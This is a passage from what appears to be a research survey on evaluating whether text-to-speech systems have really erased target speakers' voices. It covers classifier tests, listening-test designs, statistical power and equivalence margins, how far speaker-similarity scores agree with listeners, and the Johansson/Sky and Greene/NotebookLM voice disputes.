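Kim and colleagues check the variety and quality of speech that VoiceBox generates without a clip by measuring its distance from real speech. The distance was 170.2 for the original model and 177.8 after teacher-guided unlearning, compared with 164.4 between two halves of the real recordings. They attribute the increase to a loss of diversity.

Evaluators could correct the main fault of spk-ZRF by computing this distance from speaker embeddings, with one target's outputs as the first group and clip-free outputs as the second. A random voice would score close to 0, whereas a stock voice, with σ₁ = 0, would score at least σ₂². The test would need many outputs per target to estimate the spread in a hundred or more dimensions. Kim and colleagues reduced their features to 128 dimensions before comparing them.

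The poisoning methods for StyleTTS2 especially need a test of how much the output voices vary, which Lertpetchpun and colleagues don't measure. Their training pairs a target's clip with many retained speakers' styles and minimizes squared error, so the best single answer is the average of those styles. The noise in the diffusion module may prevent the model from always producing this average, and repeated outputs would show whether it does.

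### Guessing the target from the output

Evaluators can test directly whether outputs are traceable by training a classifier to guess which target's clip prompted each one. If the output does not depend on the clip, the classifier can do no better than chance, which is 10 percent for ten equally common targets. Ten targets are enough because the classifier only has to sort outputs among known targets, while a retrained verifier has to work on people it wasn't trained on.

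With 200 new outputs and ten targets, a classifier that guessed would get about 20 right on average, and would get 28 or more right less than 5 percent of the time. A test of that size can therefore detect an accuracy of about 14 percent or more. The evaluators should use the same texts for every target and take the training and test clips from different recording sessions, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognizing the room where a clip was recorded.

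Evaluators should also run the classifier on several outputs together, because averaging reduces random variation but preserves any faint trace of the target voice. Zhang and colleagues found that matching became more successful as they pooled more utterances per speaker, so a synthesizer that passes when its outputs are tested one at a time could fail when 30 are tested together.

A speaker classifier's accuracy should be compared with chance as well as with its accuracy before the change. *21Codec* (2026) describes a text-to-speech system that represents speech as tokens and supplies the speaker's identity separately. To test how much the tokens still reveal about the speaker, the developers trained a classifier to choose among 41,481 people. It was right 5.14 percent of the time, compared with 7.36 percent for an earlier design. This is a 30 percent reduction, but chance is 0.002 percent,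 so the classifier was still right about 2,000 times as often as guessing would be.

The closest thing to such a test for an erased synthesizer is a plot by Kim and colleagues, which shows the embeddings of clips and outputs for eight targets and eight retained speakers. They made it with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar points together. After sample-guided and teacher-guided unlearning, the outputs for different targets were intermixed. With teacher-guided unlearning, each retained speaker's outputs still clustered with that speaker's clips. The plot is better evidence of independence than spk-ZRF because it compares the outputs for different targets. But t-SNE can hide weak patterns, and Kim and colleagues don't report how thoroughly the outputs mixed, which a classifier trained on the same embeddings would measure.

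As with a retrained verifier, success would show that the output depends on the target, but not that it resembles the target. To find out whether this dependence endangers anyone, evaluators could erase many speakers, train a model to reconstruct some of the speakers' original embeddings from the corresponding outputs, and test it on the other speakers. This would be the reverse-engineering attack that spk-ZRF is supposed to predict.

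Even if the output voice were perfectly random, someone with the weights could still look inside the synthesizer. *RULER* (2026), which checks unlearning by examining a network's internal representations, tested a variant of the method that Chundawat and colleagues proposed. The researchers trained a network for tabular data to imitate a randomly initialized one on the records it was supposed to forget. The network passed the output tests, but when 1 percent of the data was to be forgotten, its internal representations of those records had moved further from those of the retained records than under four other methods. An erased synthesizer's internal representations might similarly distinguish a target's clip even if the output voice reveals nothing, though nobody appears to have tested this in speech synthesis.

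## Listening tests

Ordinary suppression is a claim about how the output sounds, so researchers can test it by asking people. They have four main designs to choose from:

| Design | What listeners do | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity rating | Hear two recordings and rate their likeness from 1 to 5 | How alike the recordings sound |
| Same-or-different judgment | Hear two recordings and decide whether one person made both | Whether people would take the output for the target |
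| Line-up | Hear the output and pick the closest match among recordings of several people, including the target | Whether the output sounds more like the target than like the others |
| Unprompted naming | Hear only the output and say whose voice it is, if they recognize it | Whether the output brings the target to mind |

Same-or-different judgments come closest to the mistake that an impersonator relies on, but the results depend on how readily each listener answers "same". A line-up avoids this problem because every listener has to choose a voice. With six voices, listeners who guess pick the target one time in six on average, or about 50 times in 300 independent choices. The chance that they pick it 62 or more times is less than 5 percent. Researchers should also run the line-up with an unrelated voice in place of the synthesizer's output. If listeners still pick the target more than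 a sixth of the time, the other five voices were badly chosen.

A naming test, in which listeners say whose voice they hear, works only with people who already know the target. Each listener can take it only once, because anyone who has heard the target's name will expect that voice. The text being read must also not reveal who the speaker is. People can name cloned voices without help. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), which gave characters the cloned voice of someone familiar, participants often recognized the speaker. But a failure to name the target may only mean that the recording was too short. According to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, people identify famous voices more accurately from longer recordings. Evaluators therefore need to compare how often listeners name the target before and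 after erasure, using the same texts.

### Ratings of the erased VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues recruited 25 people aged 20 to 45 who were highly proficient in English and had no expertise in audio. After a short briefing, the participants listened in a quiet room, all with the same device and volume. They rated how similar each recording was to the reference clip, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("very similar"). They also compared the quality of each recording with that of the original VoiceBox's output, from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better).

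| Recording | Similarity, targets | Similarity, retained speakers | Quality, targets | Quality, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 4.44 ± 0.36 | 4.47 ± 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 1.45 ± 0.31 | 3.12 ± 0.83 | −0.53 ± 0.28 | −0.15 ± 0.27 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 1.28 ± 0.24 | 4.67 ± 0.26 | −0.45 ± 0.23 | −0.02 ± 0.19 |
| Real recording of the same person | 3.89 ± 0.69 | 3.70 ± 0.26 | 0.22 ± 0.29 | 1.00 ± 0.26 |

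Both methods lowered the target speakers' similarity ratings to near the bottom of the scale, but only teacher-guided unlearning preserved the retained speakers' voices. Given the targets' clips, the synthesizer still produced speech of reasonable quality, rated about half a point lower than before.

Listeners rated the original VoiceBox's copies as more similar to the clip than real recordings of the same person, by 0.55 for targets and 0.77 for retained speakers. Since the difference appears in both groups, it is probably not an accident of the sample. The similarity scores show the same pattern, probably because VoiceBox copies the clip's noise and mood along with the voice. The instructions may have strengthened the effect in the listening test, since Kim and colleagues told participants to focus on speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise as well as the speaker. The ratings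 therefore measure overall similarity to the clip, including but not limited to the speaker's identity.

A change in style or background noise could therefore have contributed to the low ratings after erasure. But real recordings also differ from the clip in these ways and still averaged 3.89, so such a change is unlikely to explain most of the drop, and the typical output almost certainly sounded like someone else.

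The test included no unrelated voices, so it is less clear whether the output sounded as different from the target as an unrelated voice would. A rating of 1.28 would indicate a slight remaining resemblance if unrelated voices averaged 1.1, but not if they averaged 1.5. That average would also depend on which voices the researchers chose. The teacher's random voices presumably include both men and women, and a voice of the other sex would get a very low rating whatever else it had in common with the target.

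Some of the imitations could also have been good despite the average of 1.28. A rating of 4 or 5 is at least three points above the minimum, so at most 9 percent of the ratings could have been that high (0.28/3). For sample-guided unlearning, the limit is 15 percent. Teacher-guided unlearning is unlikely to have failed completely on one of the ten targets, because one target at 4.44 and nine at 1 would average 1.34, more than 1.28, if each target had the same number of ratings.

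Kim and colleagues don't explain what the ± values mean. The values may be confidence intervals or the spread between listeners' averages. If participants gave whole-number ratings, the values can't be standard deviations of single ratings, because whole numbers with a mean of 1.28 have a standard deviation of at least 0.45. Kim and colleagues also don't report how many recordings each listener heard. Each evaluation took less than ten minutes, which is enough for perhaps 30 or 40 pairs, or four or five for each of the eight similarity averages.

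The other two main studies, by Lee and colleagues (who developed TruS) and Lertpetchpun and colleagues (who worked on StyleTTS2), do not appear to have included listening tests. Such tests would be especially useful because both studies mostly report intermediate similarity scores, which could correspond to a recognizable voice or only a similar one.

### How often listeners accept a clone

To interpret same-or-different judgments of an erased voice, researchers need to know how people respond to clones when no voice has been erased. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested this with recordings of 220 speakers answering 32 prompts. They cloned each voice from the speaker's first two answers using ElevenLabs, a commercial service. To make pairs of different people sound similar, they matched each speaker with the person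 whose speaker embedding was closest.

The 304 listeners each judged 40 pairs, plus four attention checks, and did not know that some voices were synthetic. Barrington and colleagues calculated how often each listener answered "same" for each type of pair. The median rate was 100 percent for two real recordings of one person, 83.3 percent for a real recording and a clone, and 11.1 percent for two different people. About 59 percent of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one person, but only 27 percent did so for every pair containing a clone.

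Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. They cloned the voices with another commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3, and paired different people of the same sex, age group and accent group. Their listeners were much less willing to accept either clones or real recordings:

| Pair | "Same", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same", Tang and Groh (average over pairs) |
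|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| Real recording and clone of the same person | 83.3% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 11.1% | 26% |
| Real recording and clone of another person | 3.6% | 27% |

The recordings probably account for much of the difference. The speakers in Barrington and colleagues' study all answered similar prompts through one website, while Tang and Groh took their recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, where a person's way of speaking and microphone can change. A median also doesn't show that some listeners did badly.

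These results show that an acceptance rate can be misleading on its own. Tang and Groh's listeners judged a clone and its source to be different people in 41 percent of responses, although the system was meant to copy the voice. The same figure after an erasure might look like partial success. Conversely, an acceptance rate of 27 percent after erasure could mean that none of the target voice remains. The background rate also depends on whether the unrelated voices are synthetic. In Barrington and colleagues' test, it was 11.1 percent for real voices and 3.6 percent for clones, which is another reason to measure it on synthetic speech.

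### Listeners who know the target

Kim and colleagues' targets were readers of audiobooks, whom the participants presumably didn't know. Strangers are poor at recognizing that two different-sounding recordings come from one person. Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (2021), in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, tested this with short clips of two characters from the television series *Breaking Bad*. Familiar listeners had watched at least one season, and unfamiliar listeners had never seen the show. In the main comparison, 121 people judged pairs of clips, with one set of listeners hearing conversational speech and another hearing more expressive speech, such as shouting:

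| Clips | Listeners | Correct when one person spoke | Correct when two people spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Familiar | 72.5% | 89.9% |
| Conversational | Unfamiliar | 57.0% | 80.6% |
| Expressive | Familiar | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| Expressive | Unfamiliar | 52.4% | 66.3% |

Listeners who did not know the voices failed to recognise that two conversational recordings were of the same person in 43 percent of such pairs, compared with 27.5 percent for listeners who knew the voices. In an erasure test, each such failure counts as evidence that the developer has erased the voice.

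Familiar listeners did not simply answer "same" more readily, since they were also better at telling the two men apart. A simple index of this ability comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of same-person pairs that listeners call "same", F is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same", and z converts each share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. If listeners can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, H equals F and d′ is 0. For the conversational clips, d′ is about 1.9 for familiar listeners and 1.0 for unfamiliar ones. These figures are rough because they come from group averages.

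The difference was even clearer when other participants sorted 30 conversational clips into piles, one for each person they thought they heard. People who knew the show made a median of three piles and strangers made nine, though there were only two speakers. *Flexible voices*, a review of this research, also reports that variation in a voice generally causes the most trouble for people who don't know the speaker. Strangers can also mistake different speakers for the same person. *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity* found more of these errors than earlier sorting studies had, and suggests that scripted speech may have made the speakers sound more alike. The same could apply to audiobooks.

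A common explanation for why familiar listeners do better than strangers is that they have a stored impression of the person across many moods and situations, whereas strangers can only compare the sounds they hear. Lavan and colleagues found only partial support for this. In the paired comparisons, both groups relied equally on how similar the clips were in frequency content, so the familiar listeners' advantage must have come from something else, possibly stored impressions.

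People who know the target are stricter judges of an erasure because they are more likely to notice the target's voice in an unusual style. They are also more critical of imitations. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that clones that fool strangers may not convince listeners who know the speaker well. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of themselves and a friend. They found the clones no more trustworthy than the recordings, and sometimes less so, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher.

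A friend of the target might reject a flawed copy that would deceive a stranger, such as a bank clerk. Testers should recruit both friends and strangers, and ask the friends whether the output reminds them of anyone as well as whether it is the target's voice.

Knowing the accent also helps listeners tell voices apart. In *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception* (Njie, Lavan and McGettigan, 2022), listeners sorted voices in clips from *Derry Girls*, a series set in Northern Ireland. They were more accurate if they knew the show or the accent, although knowing the show helped more. Listeners in an erasure test who don't know the target's voice should at least be familiar with the target's accent.

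### Recordings and controls

A sound test would compare the output with several recordings of the target from different occasions, none of them the reference clip. The same recordings of the target should also be paired with four kinds of control:

| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Another real recording of the target | Shows how often listeners recognize the target at all |
| The original synthesizer's copy of the target | Shows how much there was to erase |
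| The original synthesizer's copy of an unrelated person of the same sex, age and accent | Gives the background rate of "same" answers |
| The original synthesizer's copy of a sound-alike | Shows whether listeners can distinguish the target from a similar voice |

A listening test needs copies made by the synthesizer before erasure, because some synthesizers are worse at imitation than others. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, asked listeners to rate the naturalness and similarity of several kinds of clone. Listeners rated ElevenLabs clones about as highly as human speech, but rated StyleTTS2 clones lower. If listeners rarely accept StyleTTS2's copies of a target voice before erasure, a low acceptance rate afterward is little evidence that the voice was erased.

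The recordings in a listening test should have similar audio quality. When given a clip of an erased voice, VoiceBox produces slightly worse audio than it did before the erasure, and listeners might mistake the lower quality for a different voice. Testers could match the recordings for loudness, length and background noise, pass the real ones through the synthesizer's vocoder, and choose control outputs with similar quality ratings.

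### Differences between listeners

Some people answer "same" much more readily than others. In Barrington and colleagues' statistical model of the same-person pairs, this tendency had a standard deviation of 0.745 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of a "same" answer were about 4.4 times as high for a listener one standard deviation above the average as for one equally far below. Results can also depend heavily on a few people. In Tang and Groh's study, the ten most active listeners made 30 percent of the judgments, while the median listener completed only 14 trials.

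Each person should therefore judge the same number of pairs, with equal numbers of erased outputs and unrelated controls, so that a general readiness to say "same" raises both rates. The analysis should also allow for differences between targets and recordings. If p is the probability of a "same" answer, a suitable model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·c + listener + target + recording

where c is 1 for an erased output and 0 for an unrelated voice. The last three terms are adjustments for the particular listener, target and recording, and b₁ is the effect of interest. Lavan and colleagues used a model of this type, with adjustments for each listener and for both recordings in a pair. With several targets, the effect of c should be allowed to vary between them, since erasure may work for some and fail for others.

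### A margin for equivalence

Suppose listeners answer "same" for 20 of 50 erased outputs and 13 of 50 unrelated voices. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.13), but this doesn't show that the voice is gone, because a small enough test will almost always find no significant difference. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 29 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from complete success to near-total failure.

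To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers must choose an equivalence margin, δ, which is the largest difference that is too small to matter. They should fix it before collecting data, since anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin wide enough to support equivalence. They can claim equivalence only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. The lower limit rules out outputs that are less like the target than a stranger's voice is, such as those the triplet loss seems to have produced on StyleTTS2.

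One way to choose δ is as a fraction of the gap between unrelated voices and the original synthesizer's copies. In Tang and Groh's data, this gap is 59 − 27 = 32 percentage points. If the true rates are equal, the number of judgments needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With p = 0.27, this gives:

| Margin | Share of the gap | Judgments per group |
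|---|---|---|
| 3.2 points | One tenth | 3,300 |
| 6.4 points | One fifth | 820 |
| 16 points | One half | 130 |

A margin of half the gap is too generous. Tang and Groh also had Cartesia blend two people's voices in varying proportions. When the reference speaker contributed at most 10 percent of the voice, 24 percent of responses were "same". That share rose only to 37 percent when the two speakers contributed about equally. With a margin of 16 points, an output that was half the target's voice could therefore pass.

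Using the same listeners and targets repeatedly raises the number of judgments needed, as it does for a verifier's acceptance rates. Collecting that many judgments is feasible with strangers recruited online but difficult with people who know a private individual. Twenty friends would each have to judge 41 erased outputs and 41 controls to reach 820 per group, and by the end they might be recognizing the synthesizer's quirks instead of the voice.

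## How far similarity scores agree with listeners

Similarity scores cost far less than listening tests, and two of the three main erasure studies appear to have used no listeners at all. But a low score supports a claim of ordinary suppression only if people also stop hearing the target. Researchers usually measure the agreement between scores and listeners with Pearson's correlation coefficient. For scores xᵢ and ratings yᵢ with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

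r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The coefficient is 1 when the ratings rise in a straight line with the scores, and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

### Averages and single outputs

The result depends on whether the researchers correlate averages or single outputs. Suppose three synthesizers each produce four outputs, and listeners rate each output's likeness to the target from 1 to 5:

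| Synthesizer | Scores of the four outputs | Ratings of the same outputs | Average score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

The three synthesizers' averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Across the twelve outputs the correlation is only 0.24, and within each synthesizer it is 0. A developer could use the scores to choose the best of the three synthesizers, but not to find the outputs that sound most like the target. For example, one output of synthesizer C scores 0.4 and gets the highest possible rating, while one output of A scores 0.6 and gets the lowest.

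Much of the confidence in similarity scores comes from averages. *Predictions of Subjective Ratings and Spoofing Assessments of Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (Das, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020) compared a verifier's results with the ratings of 68 English and 206 Japanese listeners. The challenge was a competition between systems that change a recording of one person so that it sounds like another. For the English listeners, a system's average similarity score correlated with its average rating at 0.85 across 31 systems that converted between speakers of one language, and at 0.82 across 28 that converted between languages. Das and colleagues caution that these figures apply to whole systems and not to individual sentences.

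The systems also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In the single-language task, the verifier accepted no outputs from two systems as the target's voice and every output from five others. The two measures agreed less among the best systems. Listeners found eight systems about as close to the target as the target's own recordings, but the verifier's error rate in separating converted from genuine speech ranged from 37 to 52 percent across those eight.

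Kim and colleagues found a large change in both the verifier's scores and the listeners' ratings after teacher-guided unlearning, but this too is only agreement between averages for a few synthesizers.

### Correlations for single pairs

In *VoxSim*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024) had twelve people rate 41,578 individual pairs of real recordings, taken from interviews with 1,251 speakers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely different speakers") to 6 ("definitely the same speaker"). They told the raters to consider only the voice, not the words, language or recording conditions. On 2,776 test pairs, similarity scores from ECAPA-TDNN, the type of verifier that Lee and colleagues use to test TruS, had a correlation of 0.768 with the average rating. The correlation was 0.752 for a verifier built on WavLM, like those used in the other two erasure studies.

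These figures may somewhat overstate agreement. Ahn and colleagues asked raters to reassess pairs if their error rate in recognizing speakers was far from the average, and discarded pairs whose ratings differed by more than 3 points. Both steps reduce disagreement between raters.

On converted speech, the correlations were only 0.512 and 0.439. The ratings came from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge. According to *SVSNet+* (2024), listeners in that challenge gave 30,864 ratings to 21,562 pairs, or fewer than 1.5 per pair. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlation even if the verifier is good. The difference in correlation between real and converted speech may therefore be smaller than it looks.

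Tang and Groh allow for this noise in their study of public figures' voices. They divided their listeners at random into two halves and compared the halves' answers to estimate how reliable the share of "same" answers was for each type of pair. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what it would be with unlimited listeners. The last two columns apply this correction to ECAPA-TDNN and to Resemblyzer, an older verifier that agreed best with listeners overall:

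| Pair | ECAPA-TDNN | Resemblyzer | ECAPA-TDNN, corrected | Resemblyzer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of real recordings | 0.86 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Two real recordings of one person | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Real recordings of two people | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Real recording and clone of the same person | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Real recording and clone of another person | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
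| Real recording and blend of two voices | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.86 for all real recordings arises largely because pairs from one person tend to get high scores and many "same" answers, while pairs from two people tend to get neither. Among pairs from two people, the corrected correlation for ECAPA-TDNN is 0.40, so its score accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in how often listeners hear one person. If an erasure works, the clip and the output are also in different voices, so the score is a poor guide to which outputs people would still mistake for the target.

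The scores agree better with listeners on the blends, which are the closest of these pairs to a partly erased voice. But the reference speaker's share of the blends ranged from none to nearly all, and such a wide range again makes a high correlation easier to get.

The verifier ECAPA-TDNN agreed with the majority of listeners on 78 percent of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the other listeners on 73 percent. A verifier may therefore predict the majority's answer about as well as one listener does, but both are wrong too often to certify a single output.

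Tang and Groh also fitted a line to the real recordings to predict the share of "same" answers from the score, and tested it on synthetic speech. For ECAPA-TDNN, this line was 1.13 times as steep as one fitted to the synthetic speech, and at high scores listeners accepted synthetic voices less often than the line for real recordings predicted. A threshold that corresponds to a certain acceptance rate for real recordings may therefore correspond to a different rate for clones. Nearly all of this synthetic speech came from one commercial system. A smaller test with clones from CosyVoice 2, a zero-shot synthesizer, included pairs of public figures who sound alike. The correlation for ECAPA-TDNN was 0.50, but with only 60 pairs from ten speakers, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.06 to 0.79.

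### Why a better verifier may agree less

Developers train verifiers to place the embeddings of different speakers far apart, even those of two sisters whose voices sound alike to people. Ahn and colleagues plotted the embeddings of several speakers and found that the clusters were far apart even when raters thought the voices sounded similar. Further training on the ratings made the clusters looser and brought similar voices closer together. It also raised the correlation on the test pairs from 0.768 to 0.829 for ECAPA-TDNN and from 0.752 to 0.835 for the WavLM verifier.

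Accuracy at recognizing speakers is a poor basis for choosing a verifier to stand in for listeners. In Tang and Groh's data, Resemblyzer agreed with people better than ECAPA-TDNN did on almost every type of pair, even though its equal error rate on pairs of real recordings was 12 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for ECAPA-TDNN. Tang and Groh did not test any verifiers built on WavLM, such as the ones that Kim and colleagues and Lertpetchpun and colleagues use.

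In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) compared 43 speech and audio models with listeners' ratings of how similar pairs of speakers sound. The speakers were 100 Japanese speakers and 52 women from an English collection. Each pair consisted of two different people of the same sex, so the obvious difference between male and female voices could not raise the correlation. Agreement was partial and varied greatly between models. WavLM did well in most of its layers, while Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech model, did worse.

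Kishi and colleagues also found that further training to recognize words weakened the agreement with listeners in the later layers of two families of models. Agreement stayed fairly steady in a version of WavLM adapted to represent speakers. Most of these models are not the verifiers used in the erasure studies, but the results show that a model can contain plenty of information about speakers without grouping them by similarity as people would.

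### What embeddings capture and miss

The size and shape of the vocal tract largely determine a voice's timbre and pitch range, while rhythm, accent and pronunciation are mostly learned. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these features speaker embeddings contain.

They took seven types of verifier, including ECAPA-TDNN and three based on WavLM, and computed embeddings for recordings by about 1,200 speakers. They then trained a simple linear model to predict measured properties of each recording from its embedding. If an embedding contains a speaker's average pitch, for example, the model should be able to recover it. They scored each prediction with

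r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. They trained the final model on the same recordings that they used to score it, so the results may be slightly too high.

The embeddings predicted average pitch and several measures of voice quality well, such as breathiness and the balance between low and high frequencies. They were poor at predicting speaking rate, the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and variation in pitch and loudness. X-vectors, an older type of embedding, contained more information about timing and variation than newer types that recognize speakers better. Carbonneau and colleagues got similar results with a nonlinear model, which can pick up information that a linear one could miss.

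Like verifiers, people use timbre and pitch, but they also notice how someone speaks. *Speech Rhythm-Based Speaker Embeddings Extraction from Phonemes and Phoneme Duration* (2024) compares embeddings with listeners' ratings of real speech and concludes that both rhythm and acoustic features matter for perceived similarity. The importance of speaking style probably depends on the listener. Carbonneau and colleagues note that people unfamiliar with a speaker find learned speaking habits hard to judge, so a verifier may agree better with strangers than with the target's friends.

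Tang and Groh's results are compatible with this but don't establish it. ECAPA-TDNN's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the judgments of listeners who could not name the speaker and 0.58 with the judgments of those who could. The second figure is based on fewer pairs, often with only a few judgments each, so noise could explain the difference.

To measure what embeddings miss, Carbonneau and colleagues propose a rhythm measure called U3D. The software

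1. divides speech into short stretches and sorts them into groups that roughly correspond to types of sound, such as vowels, nasals and silence;
2. records how long the stretches in each group last;
3. compares the durations in two sets of recordings with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the durations in one set would have to change to match those in the other.

The distance, averaged over the groups, was 2.2 between two halves of one person's recordings and 21.5 between random pairs of people. It was still 18.4 between people with nearly the same speaking rate, so the measure captures more than overall speed. But pauses account for about two thirds of that 18.4, so evaluators should report each group separately in case a synthesizer reproduces someone's vowels and nasals but pauses in different places.

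An erasure test could compare the output's rhythm with that of the target and of strangers with the same accent. This would be particularly useful for TruS, which does not change how F5-TTS derives the length of the new speech from the clip. The output therefore keeps roughly the target's average pace, however much the timbre changes, and the similarity score would barely reflect that pace.

### Why the agreement may fail after erasure

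Timbre and manner usually change together when researchers compare ordinary clones, because a good synthesizer copies both and a poor one copies neither. Suppose a listener's impression of likeness is u + v, where u is the match in timbre and v the match in manner, and the verifier's score depends only on u. If both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between score and impression is

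√((1 + ρ)/2)

With ρ = 0.8, the correlation between the score and listeners' ratings is 0.95, so the score seems an excellent substitute for listeners even though it ignores half of what they hear. Suppose an erasure method then lowers timbre similarity, u, to the same level for every output but leaves similarity of manner, v, unchanged. All the scores are now equally low, but some outputs still sound more like the target than others. The correlation was high on ordinary clones because timbre and manner varied together, and after the erasure they no longer do.

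Even without such a change, erased outputs cover a narrower range of similarity scores than a mixture of good and bad clones. After teacher-guided unlearning, most outputs probably score in the range typical of different speakers, where scores agree least with listeners. TruS outputs have intermediate scores on average, and nobody appears to have measured how listeners judge voices with those scores.

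Similarity scores would agree less with listeners if a developer trained a synthesizer to lower one verifier's score, because the training could exploit features that affect the verifier but that people hardly notice. None of the three main erasure studies appears to have trained directly against its test verifier. But Lee and colleagues chose the size of their average speaker after comparing similarity scores on the test speakers, which is a mild form of the same problem. Testing the final synthesizer with a second verifier would help, but two verifiers with similar training may miss the same features.

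To find out whether the scores still agree with listeners after erasure, researchers need ratings of outputs from the modified synthesizer. They should choose outputs from across the range of scores for each target, including the highest, and calculate the correlation between scores and ratings separately for each target. If the true correlation is about 0.4, about 270 independent outputs are enough to estimate it to within 0.1. Each output also needs several ratings, since noise in the ratings would otherwise lower the measured correlation.

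### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

Two public disputes show how much people's interpretation of a voice comparison depends on which other voices it includes. In May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined OpenAI's request to license her voice, accused the company of imitating her with Sky, one of five voices for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that Sky was the voice of another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson, but withdrew the voice during the dispute.

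NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports a comparison that a speech laboratory at Arizona State University made at NPR's request. The researchers used several models to compare ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the others, so about a dozen were at least as close. Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices often scored as more similar to Sky than Johansson's.

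The laboratory also found that Sky was slightly higher in pitch, less breathy and much more expressive than Johansson's normal speech, though the estimated vocal tract lengths were identical. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reports that another expert found no match.

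The rank shows how common such a resemblance is. It supports the listeners who thought that Sky sounded like Johansson, but it is weak evidence of copying, because 12 of any 600 actresses must be in the top 2 percent and people were discussing Johansson because they had already noticed a resemblance. If Sky were a faithful clone of her voice, she should also have ranked first on most models, so the results for Hathaway and Russell are evidence against cloning. They don't rule out that OpenAI deliberately chose an actress who sounded like her.

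The result also depends on who is in the comparison group. If many of the 600 actresses had a different accent or were much older, Johansson could rank highly because of her accent or age alone. A rank among women of her age and accent would be more convincing.

### David Greene and NotebookLM

David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026 over the male voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. His lawyers' complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google* (2026), alleges that Google trained its software on his voice and imitated his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google calls the claims baseless and says it used a paid professional actor, according to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*.

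The complaint cites a comparison by an unnamed forensic firm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the firm's software gave a confidence of 53 to 60 percent that Google had used Greene's voice in training, which the firm considers relatively high for a comparison between a real and an artificial voice. On the software's scale of −100 to 100 percent, values above zero mean that the voices are similar (PC Gamer).

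A reader who takes 53 percent for an ordinary probability will think the result little better than a coin toss. On this scale, though, it is more than three quarters of the way from the lowest value to the highest. Neither reading shows how strong the evidence is, because the reported figure comes with no error rates and no results for other people's voices. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio:

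likelihood ratio = P(result | the voice is a copy) / P(result | the voice is unrelated)

Suppose 30 percent of copies get a result between 53 and 60 percent. If 1 percent of unrelated male radio hosts also get a result in that range, it is 30 times as likely for a copy as for an unrelated host. If 15 percent of the hosts do, it is only twice as likely. Radio hosts are the right comparison because they may share a manner of speaking that Greene's listeners associate with him.

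Even a strong match would not show that Google had trained on Greene's recordings. The complaint argues that his voice could not appear in the output otherwise, but Kim and colleagues' retrained VoiceBox copied ten people's voices almost perfectly without training on their recordings. An actor with a similar voice could also produce the resemblance. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the suit offers no proof of the training.

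A federal court has since returned the case to the California state courts, according to Boies Schiller Flexner, and rejected Google's argument that federal copyright law alone governed the claims. The court did not decide whether Google copied the voice.

### Ranking the target among other voices

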